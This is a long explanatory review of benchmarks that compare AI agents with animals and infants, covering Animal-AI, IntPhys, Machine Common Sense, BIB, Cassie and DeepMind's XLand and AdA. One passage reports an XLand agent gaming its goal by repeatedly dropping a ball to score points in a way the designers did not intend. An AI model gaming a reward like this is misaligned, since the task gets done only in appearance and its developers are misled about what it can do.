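Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks, four from each category, into an online game for *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022). They compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the competition's agents. On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the agents 34 per cent. The two groups did about equally well at fetching food in an open arena and at simple choices, but the children did better in the other eight categories.

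The children had the advantage of twice as long for each task and could learn from one to the next, but the agents had practised far more. The children also played at home, where no researcher could check whether a parent was helping. The agents' failures are informative even without a comparison to the children. Both leading agents ran into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food behind it. Trrrrr got round a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but failed when it started inside the Y and the food was at the point.

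Trrrrr and ironbar each earned about 49 per cent of the points, a higher score than roughly 22 per cent of the children, but their results differed widely in individual categories. At fetching food, ironbar scored at the 97th percentile of the children and Trrrrr at the 46th. In tests with altered colours and shapes, ironbar scored at the 1st percentile and Trrrrr at the 18th. These percentiles are rough because each category had only four tasks.

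The agents also passed and failed different tests of the same supposed ability. In a delayed-gratification task, collecting a green ball ends the test, so the agent should wait for the yellow balls to arrive and collect them first. Ironbar passed with the lights on but failed a version in which they went out, and Trrrrr did the reverse. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that neither agent had a general ability to wait, and that each succeeded because of some detail of the layout.

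### Equal averages, opposite profiles

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, had warned that an agent can raise its average over a wide set of tasks by specialising in some of them, without improving at the rest. Suppose two agents each take 40 tests, ten of each kind:

| Position of the food | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Near and in view | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
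| Far and in view | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Near, behind a wall | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Far, behind a wall | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| All tests | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Agent A can handle distance but not walls, and the reverse is true of agent B. Crosby and colleagues treated a smaller spread of scores across categories, at the same average, as a sign of generality. This measure can't distinguish A from B, because their scores have the same average and spread.

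The average also depends on the mix of tests. Suppose the organisers add 60 tests with food that is far away and in view. If each agent's success rate on each kind of test stays the same, A's average rises to 68 per cent and B's falls to 32.

Burnell, Burden and colleagues, in *Not a Number* (2022), proposed relating success to features of each test, such as the distance to the food. They divide the tests into cells, as in the table, and plot the success rate in each. They also define a capability score that gives every cell with at least one test the same weight:

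capability = (sum of the success rates in the cells) / (number of cells)

For both agents this is 0.5, even after the organisers add the 60 tests. It still depends on how the evaluator draws the cells, and it doesn't distinguish A from B, so the full profile is more useful than any single number. Someone who knows only that A passes half its tests will be wrong about half the time when predicting the next result. Knowing the rates in the table, and always predicting the more likely outcome, reduces this to 15 per cent on the same mix of tests.

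Burnell and colleagues tried this on 68 of the competition's agents and 99 simple tests of fetching food in an open arena. They recorded the food's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it, all of which should affect difficulty. They then trained a model on three-quarters of the results and predicted the rest. Predictions from these three features and the agent's identity were wrong 20.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.6 per cent for predictions from each agent's average.

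Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates but very different profiles. Juohmaru did well when the food was large and close, and its failures were predictable. Sparklemotion's successes followed no clear pattern of size and distance, but it did much better with food on one side than on the other. The side should make no difference to an agent that can fetch food, so a gap like this is a sign of a shortcut.

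The method can find only the patterns that someone thought to record. Burnell and colleagues chose simple tests because the agents did so badly on harder ones. These tests had no walls, so the analysis did not cover hidden food. The original organisers had not designed the tests for this analysis, and food behind the agent tended to be further away, which makes it hard to separate the effects of distance and direction. Test designers can avoid this problem by varying one feature at a time.

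### Later agents and language models

After the contest, the organisers released all 900 tests, so these could no longer be used as hidden tests. Researchers have since built many more in the same arena. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) reports over 12,000 tests of object permanence alone.

The 2025 journal version of *The Animal-AI Environment* reports the results of training new agents on the released tests, with a standard version of PPO and with Dreamer-v3, a more recent method that had done well at Minecraft. Each agent practised on one version of every task, for 25 million steps in all, and then took all 900 tests. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 in the competition, two places above a new hand-written program. PPO would have come 61st, one place below an agent that moved at random.

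These agents had access to a third of the exact tests and to close variants of the rest, but they did not get even the inflated score that overfitting would produce. Trrrrr and ironbar had practised on none of the tests and did much better. Like these agents, they used forms of PPO, so much of their advantage probably came from their developers' choice of practice arenas and rewards. A machine that developed the way Weng and colleagues wanted would get less of this help.

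*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on the 40 tasks the children had played. The models had no special training for the arena. They received a picture, replied with a short script of moves and turns, and saw the next picture only when the script had finished. They passed some of the simplest tests and almost none of the harder ones. The children did better than the models in every category, and no model beat the average of the competition's top ten agents in any category.

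The harness, the software that connected the models to the arena, accounts for an unknown part of this. A model that turned all the way around in one move could miss food lying to its side, and models often aimed almost correctly at the food and then went past it. Each model could send only 30 scripts per test. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been harder than the reasoning the tests were meant to measure. All three models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

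*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) also draws on research with animals but uses different simulated environments. Its benchmark tests perception and prediction separately, across 23 narrow abilities, which makes it easier to see where a model goes wrong.

### When a test moves from animals to machines

A test that measures an ability in one kind of subject may not measure it in another. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of a written intelligence test that works well for people. A dog would score zero on it, partly because dogs can't read, though dogs clearly have some intelligence. Researchers who test a crow can assume that it can move about and recognise food, and that it wants to eat it. The agents that overlooked food above them lacked one of these prerequisites. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend first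 finding out where an agent can navigate reliably, then testing object permanence within that range.

A pass is just as hard to interpret. Researchers still dispute how animals and infants keep track of hidden objects, so a chick's success does not show which process it used. A network may succeed by a different process altogether, like the program that chose the larger number of foods by adding up pixels.

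The children's results show how much a test's medium affects scores. Two of the tasks required the player to push one end of a large block so that the other end would drag food off a red patch of floor. Most children did badly, although infants can solve comparable string-pulling tasks with real objects at about 42 weeks. Voudouris and colleagues point out that players could not see the whole block at once and had no way to pull. Experiments outside the game show that the children did not lack the basic ability, but there is no such evidence to help interpret the failures of an agent that exists only in the arena.

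## Infant experiments as tests for machines

Every agent and child in the Animal-AI arena had to steer towards its food, so poor steering could hide good reasoning. Psychologists who study infants face a harder version of this problem, because young infants can't walk, talk or reach reliably. One method they use, called violation of expectation, measures how long an infant looks at an event. In a classic experiment, a plank tips over towards a solid object. In one version it comes to rest on the object, and in the other it ends up flat on the floor, as if the object were no longer there. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible event, which psychologists take as a sign that the infants expected something else.

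Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, proposed a similar test in which a program watches short films of possible and impossible events and rates how plausible each film is. If the program learns by predicting the next frames, the rating can be based on its prediction error, or "surprise", which is also what rewards a curious robot. A program that has watched only possible events should predict new possible events fairly well and make large errors when something impossible happens.

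### Surprise without physics

A program can score highly on such films without any knowledge of objects. Suppose a test has 100 films of a ball rolling across a table, and in 50 of them the ball vanishes halfway. A program that subtracts each frame from the next will find an unusually large change when the ball vanishes. It can sort all 100 films correctly this way, but it would also flag a film in which someone switched off the light.

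A program can also learn the wrong rule from its training. If every training film that shows a cube ends with the plank propped up, the program may learn to expect a raised plank whenever it sees a cube, wherever the cube is. *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018) deals with this by adding films in which the cube stands to one side and the plank falls flat.

Riochet and colleagues made their test films in sets of four. In the simplest sets, each film starts with one or two objects. A screen rises to hide them, and when it drops there are again one or two objects. The two films in which the number of objects stays the same are possible, and the other two are not. Within each set, the possible and impossible films contain exactly the same frames, so a program that judges frames one at a time can do no better than chance. It could still succeed by comparing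 the first frame with the last. That method fails on the most complex films, because their impossible versions contain two violations that cancel out. For example, an object that was not there at the start appears and later vanishes.

The main measure compares films only within a set:

relative error = (sets in which the impossible films got the higher total plausibility) / (all sets)

Relative error removes the effect of differences between scenes, such as a busy background that makes every frame hard to predict, but it can also hide a fault. A program that gives every possible film a plausibility score of 2 out of 100 and every impossible film a score of 1 has a relative error of zero, though it would probably call all of them implausible if it had to answer yes or no.

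### Twenty-seven kinds of scene

*IntPhys 2019* was the first evaluation for Machine Common Sense. In this programme, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid teams to build systems with the common sense of infants and toddlers. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that followed. The evaluators, mostly developmental psychologists, wanted to find out which features of a scene caused a system to fail.

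The evaluators gave developers a program that generated practice scenes. It produced only plausible scenes and left out some of the shapes, sizes and movements in the test. Developers could also train on any other data. They knew which abilities the evaluators would test and how the infant research had guided the tests, so the limits on the practice scenes hid only the details of the test.

The test of object permanence varies three things, each with three levels:

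- **Object:** one from the practice generator, a familiar shape in a new size, or a new shape.
- **Event:** nothing impossible happens, the object disappears, or an object appears where none should be.
- **Movement:** the object flies in from off screen, slides across at a constant distance, or slides while coming closer or moving away.

The three features combine into 27 kinds of scene. The evaluators made 50 sets of these, or 1,350 scenes. Wall colours, floor textures and screens vary between sets but not within them, so two neighbouring scenes in a set differ in only one feature.

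An invented example shows why this is useful. The table gives how many of 50 scenes a program flags as implausible when the object slides at a constant distance.

| Object | Nothing impossible | Object disappears | Object appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the generator | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| New size | 7 | 44 | 45 |
| New shape | 42 | 46 | 45 |

The program is right about 366 of the 450 scenes, or 81 per cent. Its main fault appears in the first column, where changing the object's size makes almost no difference but changing its shape raises the number of false alarms from 5 to 42. The room, the movement and the event are the same in all three cells, so the new shape must be responsible. The last two cells of the bottom row are therefore misleading without the first. The program flags 46 of the 50 scenes in which a new shape disappears, but it flags nearly as many when nothing is wrong.

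With 50 scenes in a cell, chance can easily produce a difference of several scenes, so the step from 5 to 7 is not evidence of a real difference. Evaluators can repeat the comparison for every combination of event and movement. Averaging the results over nine pairs of cells instead of using one pair cuts the margin of error to a third.

Moore and colleagues report results for a related test with 24 kinds of scene, in which an object sometimes vanishes briefly on its way across the room. They describe patterns rather than exact scores. In plausible scenes, the systems did better on average when the object stayed in view than when it passed behind screens. They also did better with objects that moved in a straight line than in an arc, and some systems handled new objects better than others.

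All the systems were more likely to label a plausible scene implausible than the reverse. Moore and colleagues had found this bias in every test of object understanding they had run. One likely reason is that prediction errors have many causes. A system that can't predict movement along an arc or the appearance of an unfamiliar shape makes large errors even when nothing impossible happens, and it can't distinguish these from errors caused by a violation of physics. The bias can inflate a score. Two-thirds of the scenes in the object-permanence test contain a violation, so a program that labelled every scene implausible would be right 67 per cent of the time.

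The evaluators planned about 40 tests by the programme's end in 2024 and began to add tests that require action. In one, a system sees a reward disappear behind one of two identical screens and has to go to the correct side of the room. They had good reason to use both kinds of test, because children's results can differ between them. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a solid obstacle, but two-year-olds who have to reach for a falling object search as if the obstacle weren't there.

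Little of the later material is relevant to the infant tests. DARPA (2022) announced improvements in robots that had trained only in simulation. Moore's talk *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence* was billed as a post-mortem of the programme and was to discuss weaknesses of AI that the programme had revealed, but the published summary contains no scores. The evaluators have released all their test scenes, so developers can now train on them.

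### The agent that goes to the closer object

Another team in the programme tested expectations about other people. In the infant study behind one of its tests, a hand repeatedly reached for a ball on the left and ignored a bear on the right. The toys then swapped places. Infants looked longer when the hand reached left again and took the bear than when it reached for the ball in its new place. They seem to have expected the hand to pursue the same object rather than the same location.

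*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns infant experiments into cartoons of simple shapes that move around a grid. Each episode has eight films that establish how a shape behaves, then a test film with an expected or an unexpected ending. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier films than the expected one does, so a program that rates endings only by how different they look will tend to mark the wrong one as unexpected.

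The researchers supplied 28,000 training episodes, all with expected endings, that teach parts of each skill separately. In some, a shape crosses the grid to a single object, and in others it chooses between two objects right beside it. To pass the test, a program has to combine the two and predict that the shape will cross the grid to the object it prefers.

Gandhi and colleagues tested two neural networks that predicted the shape's next move (BC-MLP and BC-RNN) and one that predicted the next frame (Video-RNN). The table shows how often each network's prediction error was larger for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, as a percentage, where chance is 50.

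| What the network should predict | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape prefers an object, not a place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| The preference belongs to that shape, not to a newcomer | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| It takes an efficient path (both paths take equal time) | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Efficiency is expected only of shapes that were efficient before | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
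| It ignores the key when there is no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| It ignores the key when the barrier is not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| It fetches the key only when the barrier blocks its goal | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

The score of 26.3 in the first row is more informative than the scores near 50 beside it, because a network that is wrong about three times out of four has learned a rule. This network predicted that shapes would return to the same place. The other two networks tended to predict that the shape would go to the closer object, whichever object it had chosen before.

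The video network's average of 79.9 on the last three rows has a simpler explanation than that it understands what a key is for. Gandhi and colleagues found that the networks predict a shape will go straight to its goal, which works when no key is needed. In the last test, the shape fetches the key in both endings, so this rule can't distinguish them, and the scores fall towards chance. These scores are still slightly generous, because the researchers measured surprise by the single worst-predicted step after finding that alternatives such as the average gave lower scores.

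Two years later, some of the same researchers gave the test to babies. For *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the cartoons to 58 eleven-month-olds in 288 sessions over video calls, while the parents kept their eyes closed. The infants showed the predicted surprise in only two of the six tasks. They looked longer when a shape switched to a new object and when a shape that had moved efficiently took a needless detour, though the first result barely reached statistical significance. Both results had also appeared in an earlier, smaller group.

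On the other four tasks, the infants did not clearly behave as psychologists had predicted, so the benchmark compares machines with those predictions rather than with observed infant behavior. The infants may still have the abilities. In the task with the key, for example, they had never handled the tool, whereas infants in earlier studies had either known the tool or had a chance to try it.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' pattern across the six tasks. The distances were 0.297 for the video network, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. A hypothetical program that showed no surprise at anything would have a distance of 0.143. It would come closest because the infants' reactions were small on average, much as a motionless robot had the best score in the first round of REAL. A low distance is therefore evidence of infant-like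 understanding only if it is below this baseline.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) used a model whose designers specify in advance how a shape's behaviour depends on hidden causes such as its preferences. Such a model can show that certain assumptions are enough to solve the tasks, but it is weaker evidence about development, because people supplied the assumptions that an infant has to inherit or learn.

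### Training to the test on slopes and bridges

Researchers studying how babies learn to walk have long tested babies on slopes, drop-offs, gaps and narrow bridges. New walkers step straight over the edge, and an experimenter has to catch them. After several months of ordinary walking, without practice on these obstacles, babies slow down and shorten their steps before the edge. In *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025) built the same four obstacles in a simulator and tested Cassie, a two-legged robot, on them.

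The researchers began with a "blind" controller that had learned to walk on flat ground without vision. They then added a second network that could see the shape of the ground ahead, and trained versions of it in different ways:

- **Standard:** flat ground, hills, ridges, blocks and stairs, for 110,000 rounds of training.
- **Multi-test:** the four test obstacles in equal shares, for 110,000 rounds.
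- **Combined:** half standard ground and half test obstacles, for 110,000 rounds.
- **Single-test:** one obstacle only, for 20,000 rounds, with a separate controller for each obstacle.

Each obstacle had 101 levels of difficulty. Slopes, for example, ranged from flat to a vertical drop. Every controller made 50 attempts at each level, or 5,050 per obstacle, while a baby gets tired or fussy after a few dozen.

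The single-test controllers did best on all four obstacles. On gaps, the standard, multi-test and combined controllers did no better than the blind one. On bridges, none of these four controllers succeeded in more than 78 per cent of trials even at the easiest level. The multi-test controller had about 27,500 rounds of practice on each obstacle and the single-test controllers had 20,000, so the amount of practice doesn't explain the difference. Crowley and colleagues suggest that varied training interfered with learning the best strategy for each obstacle, or that it needs more time or a larger network.

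Varied practice may not always cure overfitting. In CoinRun, agents that trained on more levels did better on new ones, but Cassie's multi-test controller trained on all the obstacles and handled each of them worse than a specialist did. The two results are compatible, because CoinRun's levels all call for similar moves, whereas stepping over a gap and keeping to a bridge are different skills. The Cassie experiment also favours the specialists by testing each one only on the obstacle it was trained on. Testing the slope specialist on gaps would better show how general its skill is.

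Success rates alone would not have shown how the robot got past the obstacles. On slopes, the single-test controller braked at moderate angles, slipped on steeper ones and jumped down the steepest. Some of these movements would have damaged a real Cassie robot, but the score depended only on whether it got past the obstacle.

The researchers also checked whether the robot prepared for an obstacle before reaching it, as experienced babies do. The controllers with varied training adjusted the robot's foot placement, putting the last step about 15 centimetres from the edge before easy drop-offs and about 8 centimetres before harder ones. The robot hardly changed its speed, slowing at most from about 0.83 to 0.76 metres per second. This may be because the reward penalised any departure from the commanded speed, so the result is weak evidence that the robot couldn't learn to slow down.

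### When milestones become a syllabus

Infant research offers developmental robotics the shared scale of progress it lacks. Guerin and Rat-Fischer (2020), in *Benchmarking in Developmental Robotics*, proposed comparing robots with infants at various ages. Common tasks would let researchers compare their methods, and the ages would supply a series of targets. The findings that Riochet and colleagues collect suggest a possible scale, with object permanence at two to four months, support and stability at about six, and gravity and inertia at eight to ten.

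In *SEDRo*, Pothula, Mondol and colleagues (2020) complained that work on one skill at a time had produced "overfitted solutions". They began building a simulated childhood from the womb to twelve months, with infant experiments as the tests. In *VECA*, Park, Oh and Lee (2022) recreated all 81 items of the cognitive scale of the Bayley test, which clinicians use to check the development of children up to three and a half. Weng had suggested something similar in 2008. In Park and colleagues' trials, training with rewards did better at first than curiosity alone, but it soon stopped improving and ended only slightly above random behaviour.

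Those scores were too low for overfitting to be a concern, but success would make it one. Passing a Bayley item is informative about a child because other abilities usually accompany it. A toddler who puts three shapes into the right holes in a board has normally also learned to recognise shapes, to plan and to copy other people, and the test's publishers checked its norms on 1,700 children. As with Weng's block-sorting item, a robot that has practised only with the board can pass without any of those other abilities, and every laboratory can see what to practise from a published list of milestones.

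*Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project* anticipated part of this problem. It asks developers not to program or train each scenario into the robot, and it pairs the scenarios with questions. For example, a child-like robot that climbs a ladder to fetch a box should be able to explain why it is climbing and what would happen if the foot of the ladder were further from the wall. A robot that had only memorised the climb could not answer, though developers could prepare a robot for the questions too.

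Held-out tasks are a better safeguard, and researchers can take them from other experiments that babies of the same age pass. Easier tests that younger babies pass are also useful. If a robot passes a test of gravity but loses track of a ball behind a screen, it has probably learned a method specific to the gravity test. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a machine may acquire abilities in a different order from a baby.

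### Testing the infant findings themselves

Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, argues that AI researchers should borrow the habits of people who study babies and animals, more than their particular tests. Mitchell, a computer scientist, offers six principles:

1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human traits in other things.
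2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments for other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to check that a result is robust.
4. Find out how the system produces its answers.
5. Separate competence (having an ability) from performance (being able to show it in a particular test).
6. Study the errors, and publish negative results.

A famous precedent for the second principle is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that answered sums by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. The horse had been reading people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping. Stojnić and colleagues guarded against similar cues by asking parents to close their eyes.

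Mitchell's other example is a 2007 study in which infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill. In some scenes a second puppet pushed it up, and in others a third pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, which suggested that they prefer those who help. In 2012 other researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When these researchers made it bounce only in the hindering scenes, infants preferred the hinderer. The original team replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024, a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for either puppet.

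This dispute matters for machine tests because the Machine Common Sense programme's list of infant abilities includes a preference for those who help others. A machine that failed a test for this preference might resemble infants more closely than one that passed. Evaluators who use infant findings as a standard therefore need to check how well later studies support each finding, and ideally run the same test on infants, as Stojnić and colleagues did.

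Mitchell's fifth principle makes failures harder to interpret. Jean Piaget concluded that infants under about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for a toy under a cloth. Many later researchers attributed the failure to the search itself, which requires memory and coordinated movements that young infants may lack. Machines can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. One way to detect such failures is to include control trials in which little happens, as Moore and colleagues did.

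### Recent video and language models

Some newer video models, called video JEPAs, predict a compressed description of the next moment instead of its pixels. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports that earlier work found these models can distinguish possible from impossible events, while pixel-generating models and language models that accept images or video perform close to chance. Riochet and colleagues had suggested a possible reason years earlier. A model can correctly predict where an object will go and still make large pixel errors because it gets the texture wrong, and those errors may hide the error that an impossible event produces.

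Tests of surprise need controls even when a model uses a compressed description. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small model of this kind was consistently more surprised when objects jumped to a random place than when the scene was left alone. That comparison can't show whether the model responded to the violation of physics or just to a sudden change, so the researchers also tested objects that abruptly changed colour. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), the researchers mark where and when the violation is visible and measure the error only there, because a model's total error for a film may come from some other part of the picture.

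People have also outscored language models on tests given in words. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues used a program to generate short stories about everyday physical and social situations, then put questions about them to 147 people and four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. People generally did better, especially at working out what an object could be used for and what a character intended. These models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The stories test language as well as common sense, and no infant could take such a test.

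Tests that only require watching or reading don't show whether a system can use what it knows. Riochet and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their films, and *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tests robots on physical tasks instead. In these tasks, the target object is hidden behind clutter, under a cover or inside a drawer, following categories from infant research. As in the Animal-AI arena, evaluators first need to know that the robot can make the movements each task requires, such as opening the drawer.

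## XLand: training across a large space of generated games

The Cassie robot practised only four obstacles at once, and it did not become good at all of them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a single agent that DeepMind trained on about 700,000 games in a simulated world called XLand, then tested on games it had never played. With so many games, an agent gains little by memorising any one of them. An XLand agent also gets a new goal with each game, along with a coded description of that goal, whereas CoinRun's generator changed the layout of each level but never the goal.

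### Worlds, goals and players

An XLand task combines three things:

- **A world:** a walled landscape of floors at different heights, joined by ramps, with movable objects and starting places for up to three players. A program builds it from tiles that must fit their neighbours. On a grid of nine by nine tiles, it can produce more than 10¹⁶ layouts.
- **A game:** one goal for each player.
- **Co-players:** the agents that control the other players. Some are earlier products of the same training, and others do nothing or act at random.

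The goals come from a small grammar. It has four relations (near, see, hold and on), which apply to nine objects, two players and five colours of floor. The objects are cubes, spheres and pyramids in black, purple or yellow. These combine into 212 basic statements, each of which is true or false at any moment. The generator can negate statements, join them with "and" to make an option, and join options with "or" to make a goal. For example:

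(I hold a purple sphere AND I am near a yellow sphere) OR (I see the opponent AND the opponent is not holding a yellow sphere)

A player earns one point for every time step at which its goal is true. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. In hide and seek, each player's goal is a single statement, "I see the opponent" for the seeker and "the opponent does not see me" for the hider. With three options of three statements each, the grammar allows more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

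The agent sees the world from its own position and does not know the other players' goals. It also doesn't see its score, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded. The same goal can require very different behaviour. Holding a purple sphere is easy if the sphere is at the player's feet, but the player has to search for a long time if it is on a distant plateau, and may have to fight for it if the opponent wants it too.

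### Tasks neither trivial nor hopeless

Most randomly generated tasks would teach an agent nothing, because it would always succeed or always fail. Stooke and colleagues therefore screened each proposed task by having the agent and a player that acts at random try it ten times each. Let R be the points earned in one try. The agent trained on the task only if all three of these conditions held:

1. Pr(R_agent > a) < p, so the agent seldom gets a high score.
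2. Pr(R_agent > R_random + b) > q, so the agent usually does better than random play.
3. The average of R_random is below c, so random play is not enough.

Stooke and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a = 450, p = 0.1, b = 2, q = 0.9 and c = 5. This table applies those settings to invented tasks.

| Proposed task | Random player's average | Agent's ten scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
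| Hold a sphere at the starting point | 200 | 700 to 850 | Reject: random play is enough |
| Hold a sphere across an open floor | 1 | 300 to 800 | Reject: too easy |
| Hold a sphere at the end of a maze | 0 | 0 every time | Reject: too hard |
| Hold a sphere at the top of a ramp | 0 | 20 to 250 | Accept |

As the agent improves, the ramp becomes too easy for it, and it may begin to reach the end of the maze. The thresholds also change during training. Several agents train in parallel with different thresholds, and the system periodically replaces a weaker agent with a slightly altered copy of a stronger one. When Stooke and colleagues switched off the screening, the agent's score on the games it was weaker at fell by about 65 per cent.

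Under settings like these, an agent never practises a task that it always fails. A new agent fails nearly every task, so the first two generations trained with a different reward, which they earned for achieving a goal, then undoing it, then achieving it again. This encouraged them to move things around. Each later generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous generation.

### Scores from thousands of different games

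A good player might collect 800 points in one game and 40 in another, so a plain average would mostly reflect the games with generous scores. Stooke and colleagues divide the agent's points in each game by the most that any mixture of their existing agents could earn in it:

normalised score = agent's points / best existing agents' points

They then compute every percentile of the normalised scores from the 0th to the 50th. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at all of these percentiles and higher at one or more.

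Suppose a specialist has a normalised score of 1 in 45 games out of 100 and 0 in the other 55, while an all-rounder scores 0.4 in every game. The specialist has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.40. But the all-rounder counts as better because it scores 0.4 at every percentile up to the 50th, where the specialist scores 0. The measure therefore rewards breadth, which suits the aim of general competence better than an average does.

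The test used 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven different co-players. After two generations, the best agent earned at least one point in 91 per cent of the tasks. Its normalised score was 23 per cent at the 10th percentile and 79 per cent at the median. By the fifth generation, the share of tasks with at least one point had risen to 95 per cent, the 10th percentile score to 82 per cent and the median to 112 per cent. Scores could exceed 100 per cent because the test measured them against a fixed set of older agents. A score above 100 per cent therefore means that the new agent beat the older ones, but does not show how close it came to perfect play.

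Stooke and colleagues examined the 5 per cent of tasks in which the agent never scored, and concluded that no person could have scored in them either. Nearly all required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which an unwilling opponent can prevent.

### Games written by hand

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks themselves, including versions of capture the flag, hide and seek, and king of the hill. Many contained situations that the generator produced very rarely or could not produce. Without any practice on these tasks, the agent earned at least one point in 36 of the 42 and averaged 585 points out of a possible 900. One of the 36 tasks rewarded the agent for staying where it started.

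Some of the successes look like real skill. The fifth-generation agent could usually take the opponent's flag and return home. When hiding, it moved away from the seeker and put a platform between them. In a puzzle that required three cubes to stand in a certain order, it moved them around for most of a minute, found the right arrangement and then left them in place, although it could not see its score.

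Another task was to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly picked the ball up and dropped it, earning points while it was in the air. This satisfied the stated goal but was not what the designers intended. The next generation threw the ball up the slope and blocked its path.

The six failures fall into three groups:

- In three tasks, the agent had to lead or herd another player to a certain place.
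- In two, it had to use objects to cross a gap or climb to a higher floor. It had once thrown a slab against a ledge, frozen it there and walked up it, so its skill at building ramps was at best unreliable.
- In one, it could see a cube but had to take an indirect route to reach it, much like the detours in the Animal-AI Olympics. It did score in a similar task where the target was a floor.

Stooke and colleagues state in their abstract that the agent scores in every evaluation level that people can solve. This is true of the generated test but not of the hand-written tasks. They excluded generated tasks with goals about moving the opponent because the opponent would not cooperate. The herding failures cast some doubt on this exclusion. In the hand-written herding tasks, the other player was programmed to follow the agent, which made the goal achievable, and the agent still failed.

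The agent could learn quickly, however. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, it earned 39 per cent of the maximum points without practice and 77 per cent after about 30 minutes of training on each task. An agent trained from scratch for the same amount of time earned 9 per cent. The trained agent even learned the easier task of leading another player. By Chollet's definition, this fast learning is better evidence of intelligence than the agent's scores without practice.

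### AdA: learning within a few attempts

That extra training changed the agent's network. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called AdA that learns a new task without changing its network, by using its memory of earlier attempts.

They first added a new kind of rule to XLand. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The game can hide some or all of its rules, and some rules are dead ends that destroy objects the player needs. In one hand-written task, the player must hold a black cube that does not exist yet. One pair of objects will create it, while another pair will disappear and make the task impossible, and the player can only find out which is which by trying.

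AdA makes several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each, and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. In training it had between one and six attempts and learned from the reward in all of them, so it could earn more reward overall by exploring early and using what it found in later attempts. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of simulated play, on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion.

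A method called prioritised level replay chose its tasks. It estimates how much AdA still has to learn from a task by comparing its predictions with what happens:

error = |r + γ · v(next) − v(now)|

Here v is the reward that AdA expects from a given moment on, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. A large error in the final attempt suggests that AdA has not mastered the task even after trying it several times. The method keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the largest errors and trains AdA on them. In a comparison, it beat a filter similar to the one in the first XLand, and both did far better than choosing tasks at random.

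Given more attempts, AdA improved on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 held-out tasks from the generator. Bauer and colleagues compared it on 30 hand-written tasks with 100 people, who first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and rules. As the number of attempts rose from one to eight, AdA's typical score increased at least as steeply as theirs.

AdA therefore matched people's speed only in that it needed about as many attempts at a new task. It had practised for far longer beforehand, while the players had a lifetime of experience with real objects but had to use a lagging display. Bauer and colleagues also chose their best agent's settings by comparing agents on the same hand-written tasks. Although AdA never trained on these tasks, they influenced its developers' decisions, so they provide weaker evidence of developer-aware generalisation. The researchers did little tuning,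 so the effect on the score is probably small.

### More tasks or more varied tasks

Bauer and colleagues trained agents on two pools of tasks. The smaller had 200 million tasks, from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and the larger had 25 billion, from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool did better on held-out tasks, and the advantage was greater for a larger network. The researchers think this suggests that large networks are especially prone to overfitting to a small pool.

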